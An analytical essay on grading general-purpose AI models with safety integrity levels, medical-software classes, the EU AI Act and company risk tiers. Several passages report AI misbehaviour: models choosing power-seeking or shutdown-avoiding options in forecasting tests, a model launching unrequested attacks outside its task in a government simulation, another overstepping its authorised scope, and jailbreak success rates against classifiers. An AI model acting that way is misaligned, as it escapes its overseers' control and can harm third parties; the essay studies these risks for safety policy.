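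Analysts draw societal risk as an F-N curve, which plots the frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people against N. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and reject a plant whose curve rises above it. HSE has published one point for such a limit. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Dutch planners long used a line that allowed a hazardous plant to kill ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years and 100 or more at most once in ten million years, so an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be a hundred times rarer.

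An F-N curve separates two kinds of harm that a yearly total combines. If 520 of the specimen's users die in a year after 520 unrelated wrong answers, the curve shows frequent accidents with one death each. If one faulty update leads to all 520 deaths, the curve shows a single accident far to the right, where the limits are much stricter. The specimen could cause harm in both ways, so its provider needs one limit for ordinary errors and another for errors that reach many users at once.

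### 520 billion conversations a year

Ten billion conversations a week add up to 520 billion a year. At one fatal error per billion conversations, the specimen would cause 520 deaths a year. To hold deaths to one a year, the provider would have to reduce the rate to one per 520 billion conversations, or about two per trillion. If it then divided this allowance among 100 kinds of fatal error, as the British authority did for Concorde, each kind would be allowed about two per 100 trillion.

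One user has 520 conversations a year. At one fatal error per billion conversations, the user's annual risk of death is about one in two million, which meets the target of one in a million that the dose calculation assumed for members of the public. An analyst who considered only individual risk would therefore accept a model that causes 520 deaths a year.

Each way of counting gives a different integrity level. The table assumes a conversation lasts six minutes, so the results fit the hourly bands of IEC 61508. All figures are illustrative.

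| What the analyst counts | Target | Fatal errors allowed per conversation | Deaths a year among all users | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's year | One death per million users a year | 1.9 per billion | 1,000 | SIL 3 |
| One hour of use | One fatal error per billion hours | 1 per 10 billion | 52 | SIL 4 |
| All users' conversations | One death a year | 1.9 per trillion | 1 | None; about 50 times stricter than the limit of SIL 4 |

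When a plant's requirement goes beyond SIL 4, engineers add independent layers of protection, because the IEC does not accept a claim that high for a single system. The specimen's provider would have to do the same or reduce the number of dangerous conversations.

The result also depends on what the analyst treats as one system. If that is the provider's entire service, one death a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour, which is too high a rate for even SIL 1. The death toll is the same as in the last row of the table, but the service handles 59 million conversations an hour. IEC designed its bands for a function that protects one plant, and they don't specify which unit suits a service with a billion users. The conversation is the better unit, because a provider tests and improves the model's answers to individual requests.

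The target of one death a year is also an assumption. IEC bases tolerable risk on the values of society, and people tolerate very different death tolls in different activities. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year worldwide, yet no regulator withdraws cars for that reason. No accepted figure exists for a general-purpose model, so anyone who sets a level from aggregate exposure has to justify the number of deaths they treat as tolerable as well as their estimate of the number of conversations.

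### From distress to harm

Once people use the product, the provider can also estimate what share of conversations is dangerous to answer wrongly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week in October 2025, around 0.15 percent of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05 percent of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts the first figure at 1.2 million people a week, based on ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The same share of the specimen's users would be 1.5 million.

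These are signs of distress, not harms that the model caused. OpenAI points out that such symptoms exist in every society, and that a growing user base will include people who have them. The 1.2 million figure is closer to a measure of exposure, like the number of aircraft landings, than to a count of harms, like the number of crashes. The estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can change the result considerably when the conversations are so rare, and that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

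To estimate harm, an analyst would also need to know how often the model responds badly and how often a bad response changes what the person does. OpenAI publishes only partial data on how often the model responds badly. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 model behaved as the company wanted in 91 percent of cases. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so it would be wrong to apply the remaining 9 percent to 1.2 million people. The company estimates that responses falling short of its standard became 65 percent less frequent in real use, but it doesn't publish the rate. The standard is also partly a matter of judgment, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

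### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A provider cannot run nearly enough tests before release to check a limit of two errors per trillion conversations directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict a model's behaviour over many more questions than the testers ask. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which developed the models they tested.

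If a tester asks a dangerous question once and the model refuses, the model passes. If the tester asks the same question 10,000 times, the model may give a harmful answer ten times. Jones and colleagues call this share, here one in 1,000, the question's elicitation probability. Measuring it gives testers a number for each question in place of a pass or a fail, and they can then study how the highest numbers grow as they add more questions. The method has four steps:

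1. Draw a sample of questions like those that users will send, and estimate each question's elicitation probability, p.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of questions the model will receive in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

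The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a sample follow one of three distributions, one of which, the Gumbel, gives a straight line on this scale.

Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, and the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst question in 100,000 would then have a probability of about one in five. A test of 100 questions would almost certainly show no harmful answer, but among users sending 100,000 questions, somebody would have a good chance of getting one.

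Jones and colleagues also forecast what they call aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n questions gets a harmful answer when users ask each one once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If every question had a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful answer, 1,000 questions would have a 0.1 percent chance of producing at least one, and a million questions would have a 63 percent chance. This matters most for harms such as help with a weapon, where a single answer might be enough. Jones and colleagues found in experiments that aggregate risk could be high even when no individual question had a high probability of eliciting a harmful answer.

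For the main experiments, they had a model write 100,000 questions seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these questions and compared the forecast with the results on much larger sets. For comparison, they used a simpler method that assumes the scores follow a normal distribution and does not treat the extremes separately. They measured average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts these errors into factors.

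| Forecast | Typical error, line through the ten highest scores | Typical error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of questions above a chosen probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Aggregate risk over up to 500,000 questions, from 1,000 tested | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

The forecasts were more accurate when the test set was larger. With 900 questions in testing and 90,000 in use, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the highest probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

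Another experiment used ordinary instructions instead of hostile questions. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up a model for a job such as sales or medical help. They gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as seeking more power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of the bad option was off by 0.05 on average. These conditions are close to those facing a provider whose model thousands of integrators will configure differently, although a model's choice between written options may not match what it does in a real product.

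The method has not been tested near the specimen's scale. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. To stay within that range, the specimen's provider would need 520 million test questions for one year's traffic. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at larger scales, but they could not check this because producing billions of real answers costs too much. They also assumed that test questions come from the same population as real ones, an assumption that fails when attackers adapt or people find new uses. Their experiments used models from 2024.

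The forecasts are typically off by a factor of 20, and a SIL band covers only a factor of ten, so they are too coarse to show that a model meets a particular level. They also predict harmful answers rather than injuries. They are more useful as an alarm. Jones and colleagues suggest that a provider could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and use it to predict how much longer the model can run at low risk.

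### One error in many deployments

The model's users and integrators all depend on the same weights, but whether they experience a failure together depends on how likely the model is to make the mistake each time. If a question elicits the mistake with probability near one, nearly every product that sends it will get the bad answer. If the probability is one in 1,000, the failures will be scattered across products and days, and will look like unrelated accidents.

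The provider needs a separate limit for errors that affect many users at once. Suppose an update makes the model confuse two strengths of a children's syrup, and 10,000 parents a week ask about that syrup. If the provider takes a week to notice and one wrong dose in 100 is fatal, the update causes 100 deaths. Under HSE's criterion, an event with at least 50 deaths should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. A provider that releases an update every month would have to keep the chance of such an error below one in 60,000 per update. An average over a year of good answers would not show whether it had met that limit.

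Faults in shutdown code take longer to appear. If the fifty plants in the earlier example install the same faulty trip logic, and each plant needs its trip once in ten years, the first plant will need it after about ten weeks on average. An accident there would warn the other 49 only if their engineers knew that the same model had written their code. The car assistant could fail more suddenly, because a bad update behind the API could affect every car on the road at once.

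Aviation engineers deal with this problem within one aircraft. The FAA recommends a common mode analysis, in which engineers check whether failures they treated as independent could share a cause, such as an error in specification, design or maintenance. For a general-purpose model, the analysis would have to extend across companies. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many system failures result from drawing the system boundary too narrowly. One of their examples is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed Windows computers around the world. They expect that AI's ability to use language will embed it more deeply in its social surroundings than its developers may recognise.

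Sharing one model also has an advantage. A provider that runs the model behind an API can correct an error for every customer at once, while a carmaker with a faulty part has to recall cars. The calculation should therefore include the speed of correction. If the provider noticed the syrup error within a day, the expected number of deaths would fall from 100 to about 14. A provider that has published its weights can't do this, because it doesn't control the copies.

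### Benefits and popularity

Critics object that scale multiplies a model's benefits as well as its harms. In the earlier illustration, the specimen contributed to twelve serious overdoses a week but prevented eight others, and with half as many users it would have prevented only four. A cap of one death a year would be a poor rule for such a product, because the provider could comply by turning people away, and some of them would go back to guessing the dose.

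Supporters can drop the cap and keep the rest of the view. A round of extra testing costs about the same whether a model has a million users or a billion, but the number of deaths it prevents grows with use. If the specimen makes one fatal error per billion conversations, testing that removed a tenth of those errors would save 52 lives a year. The same spending on a rival model with the same error rate and a thousandth of the traffic would save one life in about 19 years. Under the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable, the rival's provider might show that the cost was grossly disproportionate, but the specimen's provider could not. The benefits of scale do not justify skipping the testing unless it makes the model refuse questions it would have answered well, a loss that analysts should count.

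A related complaint is that the view punishes success, since a company's obligations would grow because people like its product. A more troubling problem is that a rule based only on total deaths would let small providers be careless. If each provider may cause one death a year through wrong doses, and, as before, the parent follows every answer and one dangerous answer in 100 is fatal, then each provider could give about 100 dangerous answers a year, even if it answered few dose questions.

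| Provider | Dose questions a year | Limit from each child's risk | Limit from one death a year | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specimen, a billion users | 5.2 million | 1 in 5,000 (SIL 3) | 1 in 52,000 (SIL 4) | SIL 4 |
| Rival, a million users | 5,200 | 1 in 5,000 (SIL 3) | 1 in 52 (SIL 1) | SIL 3 |

At the rival's limit of one dangerous answer in 52, a child whose parents used its app would face a risk of about one in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the target. ISO does not count vehicles, which protects buyers of rare cars from the same result. The sensible rule is to calculate both limits and apply the stricter one, so that aggregate exposure can raise a level but never lower it. Regulators would also have to add up use of the same weights across brands and integrators, or a provider could lower its level by selling one model under ten names.

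### Reach and training compute in the AI Act

European lawmakers used exposure as one way to identify models whose providers should have extra duties. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

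Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it makes its own decision, including the model's size, training data, training compute, test results and two measures of reach. The law presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The other measure is the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold. The specimen's reach would make it a strong candidate even if its provider had trained it with less compute than the threshold.

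The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties apply in full or not at all, so a model with 20,000 business users and one with two million fall into the same category. No European standard sets finer grades either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and pointed providers to the Code of Practice instead.

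Training compute is a poor measure of exposure. A research model that took 10²⁶ operations to train but has fifty users has almost no aggregate exposure, while a small model installed on a billion phones has a great deal. However, lawmakers used compute as evidence of capability, and Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. Compute is also more practical to use because the provider knows the figure when training ends, whereas it learns how many people use the model only after release, when it can no longer change how it trained the model.

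The provider can forecast its exposure before training, as an aircraft maker estimates the hours a new type will fly. It can derive a provisional level from the forecast and recalculate as use grows. Under the limit on total deaths, a tenfold increase in users raises the required level by one. If the specimen had started with 100 million users, the limit for dose questions would have been one dangerous answer in 5,200, which is SIL 3. Growth to a billion users would have raised the level to SIL 4 without any change to the model.

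## The view that a model should start in a strict default tier

The limits calculated for the specimen so far rest on traffic counts, surveys of parents and estimates of how many overdoses kill, and its provider would have few of these on the day of release. Supporters of a fifth view would put every general-purpose model in a strict default tier until analysis justified another. The provider would have to supply evidence to move the model to a lower tier.

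One argument for a strict default is that too strict a grade wastes the provider's money and time, whereas too lenient a grade may go unnoticed until someone dies. Another is that the provider is best placed to find out how people use its model and how often it errs, but it benefits from not investigating if unexamined models get a lenient grade.

### Medical software that nobody has classified

Medical device manufacturers already work under such a rule. Clause 4.3 of IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, requires the manufacturer to assign each software system to Class A, B or C. Until the manufacturer does so, the requirements of Class C, the strictest, apply. According to the Johner Institute, this default also covers all of the software's components.

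In simplified terms, Class A is for software that cannot cause injury, Class B for software that can cause only non-serious injury, and Class C for software that can cause serious injury or death. Under the 2015 wording, which Johner Institute's *Software Safety Classes (IEC 62304) versus Levels of Concern (FDA)* reproduces, analysts judge the harm that remains after accounting for safety measures outside the software.

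The class then determines how much work the developers must do and document. For Class A, they write down the software requirements, test the complete system and record the release. Class B also requires an architecture and further verification, and Class C adds a detailed design.

When classifying the software, the manufacturer must assume a failure probability of 1, so careful programming doesn't justify a lower class. The dose calculation for the specimen likewise started from the assumption that every answer was dangerous.

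A hypothetical infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, shows how software can move to a lower class. A software fault could run the motor ten times too fast and kill the patient, so the software is Class C. The manufacturer then fits a motor that physically can't exceed a harmless rate. If the worst remaining fault would cause only slight injury, the software drops to Class B. The Johner Institute lists other measures that count, such as a second software system on its own hardware that checks the first and intervenes, or a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them. The manufacturer has to show that each measure works, usually through usability tests if the measure relies on a person.

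A monitor inside the same software system may well reduce the risk, but it does not lower the class. As under IEC 61508, provably independent components can hold different classes, although the system as a whole keeps the highest.

According to AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the American edition of IEC 62304, establishing that medical device software is safe "requires knowledge of what the software is intended to do". The Class C default therefore grades only ungraded products whose makers already know their purpose. The specimen's terms exclude medical uses, so its provider would say that it makes no medical device, and clause 4.3 would never apply.

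If it did apply, it would clearly cover the parent's question. AAMI tells manufacturers to consider harm that software causes indirectly, for example by giving misleading information that leads to inappropriate treatment. Telling the parent the wrong painkiller dose for a feverish child fits that description, and since the child could die, the specimen would be Class C.

### Dangers that AI companies could not rule out

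The developers of the most capable AI models have their own tiers, and several have put a model in a higher tier without knowing whether it belonged there. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASL). It modelled them loosely on biosafety levels, which set how securely a laboratory must contain an organism based on how dangerous it is.

Under Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, a model started at the baseline, ASL-2, and moved up when it reached a capability threshold. It also moved up one step if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below the next threshold. This second condition works like the Class C default, except that unclassified medical software starts at the top of the scale.

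The condition first took effect in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3, but that the company had begun preparing for models that might. The Claude 4 system card, which reports Anthropic's safety tests, describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The groups were small and the margins of error wide, so the result did not show whether the model had passed the threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 provisionally and kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, at ASL-2.

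ASL-2 had required Anthropic to train its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and to defend the weights against opportunistic thieves. The ASL-3 measures have to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. For Opus 4, the company added classifiers, which are separate models that monitor conversations in real time and block help with CBRN weapons. It also tightened security around the weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

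OpenAI grades models separately for each kind of danger under its Preparedness Framework. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) rates it High for biology and chemistry, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because of this rating, OpenAI added refusal training, always-on automated monitors, and procedures for acting against suspect accounts.

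OpenAI did the same for computer attacks in February 2026. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it treated that coding model as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. It monitored use more closely and set up a scheme to give vetted security professionals fuller access.

The case of GPT-6 Astra went further, because OpenAI first suspected and then concluded that the model had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that rating. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first Critical model. The rating covers, for instance, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended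 systems without human help. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests of this kind.

Later tests suggest the caution was reasonable. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

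Companies don't always move a model to a stricter tier when the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic decides how far below a threshold a model must be, so the strictness of its default depends on how much doubt would lead it to act.

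### Risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice

Providers of models that pose systemic risk can sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though a provider may also use the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current one, so that the provider has decided in advance what it will do next. The provider states which safeguards each tier would require and estimates when the model will reach the next tier.

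Signatories must consider four risks and look for others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for the limits of their evidence. This margin partly serves the purpose of a default, since greater uncertainty should lead to stronger safeguards. But the AI Office does not place an unexamined model in any particular tier, and providers choose the boundaries between tiers.

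### Capability tiers and integrity levels

| | SIL (IEC 61508) | Class (IEC 62304) | Company tiers | Code of Practice tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the grade | Risk reduction the system needs | Worst harm left after outside measures | What the model can do | What the model can do, optionally with other measures |
| Harms covered | Any that the hazard analysis finds | Any injury through the device | A few severe ones, such as weapons and cyberattacks | Four named risks and others the provider identifies |
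| Grade before analysis | None | Class C | Baseline, or one step up if the company can't rule out the next threshold | None fixed |
| What the grade demands | Rigor in development and a failure rate | Design, testing and documents | Safeguards against misuse and security for the weights | Safeguards and security |

The main difference is in the first row. A company tier responds to harm that a model could do by working well. Opus 4 raised concern because its help was good enough to improve someone's plan for a weapon. An integrity level guards against harm from failure, as when a trip stays open or a model gives the wrong dose. Training that makes the specimen better at medicine could reduce its dosing errors but also improve its biology enough to move it into a higher company tier. The SIL required for dose answers would stay the same.

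This difference also explains why the tiers call for different work. Anthropic and OpenAI respond to a higher tier mainly by controlling who can obtain a dangerous output or steal the weights. They do not have to show that engineers followed a stricter development process, and they set no maximum rate of wrong answers. Some of their safeguards have a measured failure rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues, an Anthropic-led team, tested an early version of the company's classifiers on 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

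If the classifier were a safety trip in a plant, a failure rate of 4.4 percent would put it in the SIL 1 band. The comparison is only rough, because attackers look for weaknesses in the classifier, while a trip guards against physical hazards such as overpressure. A SIL 1 guard may still be a worthwhile layer in front of a model that already refuses most requests, but nobody can tell from the tier's name how reliable the guard is.

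One of OpenAI's recent decisions did concern failure. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. An engineer deciding whether to let a model operate a car's controls would have the same worry. OpenAI could act on the test results without a capability tier, but an integrity level would also have limited how often the model may overstep.

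### The drug question in a strict tier

If Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules applied to the specimen model and it reached their higher tiers, its provider would protect the weights and install classifiers to block help with weapons and cyberattacks. If a parent then asked about a painkiller, the weapons classifier would correctly let the question through, but nobody would have had to test whether the model's answer was right.

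The Code of Practice comes a little closer, because signatories must consider risks to public health in addition to the four compulsory risks. A provider could therefore choose to define a tier for medical errors. It could also decide that scattered overdoses are not systemic, since the AI Act reserves that term for serious effects that can spread at scale. A bad update that made the model confuse two strengths of a children's syrup would be harder to leave out, because the same error could reach many users.

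A strict default for ordinary failures would therefore need different content. IEC 62304 is a useful starting point because it specifies tasks instead of a numerical target. The table applies the main Class C tasks to the specimen's answers about doses.

| Class C task | What the specimen's provider could do |
|---|---|
| Software requirements | Write down what a safe answer contains: weight, age, interval between doses, daily maximum, when to call a doctor |
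| Architecture | Describe the model, its filters and its search tool, and how they connect |
| Detailed design | No close equivalent for the weights; record the training data and methods |
| Verification of parts | Test the filters and search tool separately; the weights don't divide into parts |
| System testing | Put realistic dose questions to the complete app and have pharmacists mark the answers |
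| Release | Record the version, its settings and its known faults |

Most of this is ordinary work that a well-funded provider could do before release, without knowing which parent will ask, but the detailed design is an exception. In conventional code, a reviewer can read the design and find a wrong limit before any test reveals it. Nobody can read the model's weights that way, so Class C would lose part of its value when applied to a model, and the provider would have to rely more on testing and guards.

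However, the provider could only write requirements for topics it had thought of. It would cover painkillers early, because parents often ask about them, but it might never cover mixing cleaning products in a closed room.

The default would affect the other two uses less, because in both cases someone else does the analysis. The carmaker's own ratings replace the default inside its car. The plant already has to fully review code from an unproven tool, so the engineer's shutdown code is under something like a strict default. A strict default would have the most effect on direct use of the chat app, where there is no integrator to derive a level.

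### What the strictness costs

Critics object that a high default could add a lot of work without a matching gain in safety. In medical software, the extra work is small enough that the Johner Institute advises manufacturers not to waste time arguing for a lower class. It recommends professional software development throughout, which would satisfy Class C anyway, and warns that a lower class makes undetected errors more likely. The institute sells training in the standard, and it bases this advice on experience, without data on device failures.

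The committee revising IEC 62304 also seems to find fine grades less useful. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft replaces the three classes with two levels of rigor, and the higher level covers the old Classes B and C. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that some members of the German committee want to keep some distinction between B and C in the development plan. Either way, the IEC 62304 precedent is weak evidence that a strict default adds little burden, because the manufacturers it binds were going to write a design and test their code anyway.

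Users bear some of the burden of a strict default tier for a model. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run it. The same rise in refusals for the specimen would mean 38 million more a week. Those classifiers targeted only a narrow range of weapons, and Anthropic designed the safeguards for Opus 4 to refuse very few topics. A default tier that covered every serious harm would affect far more of the specimen's conversations, including those about medicines, electrical repairs, medical symptoms and children's car seats.

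A provider might also meet the tier in the easiest way, by refusing all dose questions. In the earlier illustration, refusing would cause eight more serious overdoses a week than answering, but the provider would have an excellent record because its model never gave a wrong dose.

This objection defeats a tier that counts only harmful answers. Supporters can fix the rule by treating a refusal as a possible failure and setting requirements for what the parent does. For dose questions, the test would be whether parents gave a safe dose or reached a pharmacist. Measuring that takes more effort than counting refusals, but it removes the reward for refusing.

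Small providers object that a company with a thousand users would begin in the same tier as one with a billion, although it could cause far less harm in total. But each of its users needs as much protection as a user of the larger company, just as the buyer of a rare car needs as much protection as the buyer of a common one. A fairer remedy than an exemption is to make the tier easy to leave when the product is simple. A company that sells only a limerick generator, with a filter that rejects everything else, should need a few days of testing and no review by a pharmacist.

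### Tiers that companies can rewrite

AI companies write their own policies, apply them to their own models and can change them, whereas a manufacturer of infusion pumps can't rewrite IEC 62304. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the release of Opus 4 on these grounds. Anthropic's 2023 policy had promised to define the next tier, ASL-4, before training ASL-3 models, and a later version had dropped the promise.

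A commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had technically broken any commitment, since it had only treated Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. This is a weakness of provisional ratings. If some duties depend on a finding that a model has reached a tier, a company can avoid them by applying the safeguards indefinitely and never making the finding. IEC 62304 does not have this problem because its Class C requirements apply both to software that a manufacturer has placed in Class C and to software it has not classified.

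Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy with Version 3.0, which relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a company can loosen its own commitment in response to rivals, whereas under a safety standard, a hazard in a chemical plant does not become more tolerable because the plant next door is also dangerous.

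Defenders of company tiers can point out that standards committees work slowly. The Johner Institute reports that the working group revising IEC 62304 had to address almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and may not publish the new edition until 2029. OpenAI went from its first High rating for cyberattacks to its first Critical one in seven months. A committee working at the IEC group's pace would not have finished defining High by the time Astra needed its controls.

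Companies can act quickly without having the final say, though. Signatories to the Code of Practice must give the AI Office their frameworks and explain any updates, so a regulator can at least see when a threshold changes. A stronger rule would let companies raise a tier at once but require outside agreement before they lower a tier or weaken its requirements. Companies could then still take precautions as quickly as Anthropic and OpenAI did, and the changes that worry critics most would face an outside check.

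### Evidence for moving down

A strict default encourages analysis only if the analysis can move a model to a less strict tier. If no evidence would ever be enough, the model stays in the top tier permanently, and the provider has little reason to do more than the minimum.

Medical device makers have known ways to justify a lower tier. They can show that the remaining harm is not serious, add a measure outside the software, or separate a component from the rest. AI companies mostly rely on tests that show a model lacks a dangerous ability. This worked for Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, but it becomes harder as models improve. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that the model had roughly saturated most of the automated tests of its ability to do AI research, so they no longer helped to rule out the next tier. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of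 whom thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

The survey asked people who knew the model well, and their answer may have been correct. But they worked for the company whose tier was in question, and 16 opinions are weak evidence for such a large decision. No standards body has yet defined a better way to rule out a stricter tier.

| Ground for a lower grade | Medical device | Specimen | Difficulty |
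|---|---|---|---|
| No serious harm remains | Program that only displays the time | Radio commands in the car | Rarely true of the open chat app |
| Measure outside the software | Motor with a physical speed limit | Independent guard on dose answers | The guard must not share the model's mistakes |
| A person checks | Nurse confirms the value | Parent compares the answer with the leaflet | The provider must show that parents do |
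| Separate component | Display on its own hardware | Filters and search tool | The weights can't be divided by topic |
| Missing ability | Not a ground | Model fails tests on weapons | Says nothing about wrong doses |

The independent guard is the most promising of these for the parent's question, because a provider can test a modest claim about it without much work. Suppose the provider claims that the guard stops at least nine in ten dangerous dose answers. If the guard missed one in ten, the chance of its catching 29 in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5 percent. A run of 29 successes therefore supports the claim with 95 percent confidence. Supporting a claim of at least 99 in 100 with the same confidence would take 299 successes in a row.

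These numbers are small enough that a provider could repeat the test every week. In the earlier calculation, a guard that stopped nine in ten dangerous answers lowered the requirement for the model from SIL 3 to SIL 2. Finding the test cases is the difficult part. They have to be dangerous answers of the kind the specimen really gives, in the language tired parents use, and the provider has to find them without using the guard it is testing. Cases the provider invents would probably be easier for the guard to catch.

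Evidence about one version of a model may not hold for the next. AAMI gives software maintenance the same importance as development, because many medical device incidents come from servicing and maintenance, including inappropriate updates. The specimen's provider should therefore tie each lower grade to the exact weights, settings and guard that it tested. If it retrained the model for an unrelated purpose, such as writing better limericks, the dose answers would return to the default tier until the provider repeated the tests. A provider that publishes its weights can't correct the downloaded copies, so it would have to justify any lower grade before the first download.

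## Whether the foreseeable uses of a general-purpose model can be listed

To set a model's level from the worst reasonably foreseeable use, a provider first needs a list of uses. If it can write that list before release and be fairly sure that nothing serious is missing, it can derive a level. Otherwise, it can only put the model in a default tier or refuse to grade it until somebody builds it into a system. Much of the disagreement between the views is about whether such a list is possible.

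Which uses a provider must list also depends on how it assigns the integrity level. A provider that assigns the highest level any use requires can leave out harmless uses, as long as it has found the most dangerous one. A provider that counts aggregate exposure must list every dangerous use and its frequency, because the deaths from each use add to the total. A provider that writes a safety manual needs to list only the uses it wants the manual to cover.

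Some guidance assumes that developers can list a model's foreseeable uses. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), published at the University of California, Berkeley, makes identifying "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses" a minimum expectation. It also calls for developers to track important risks that nobody can yet measure.

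### A hazard analysis of a code-writing model

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt made at OpenAI. It analyses Codex, a model OpenAI trained on public code, using a method based on MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety.

Hazard analysts normally start out knowing what a system can do and how it tends to fail. Nobody knew this about Codex, so the team analysing its hazards first tested it with prompts of increasing complexity. Codex could handle two or three interacting variables but struggled with four or more. It failed every task in which several processes had to run at once without interfering with each other, and it could not turn the requirements for a whole system, such as an aircraft, into code.

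With those results, the team looked for hazards under six headings: applications, alignment, product design, law, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. It judged them against four kinds of loss: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors of judgement caused by misinformation from the model. The published summary includes about twenty hazards, and the team left out the full list for lack of space.

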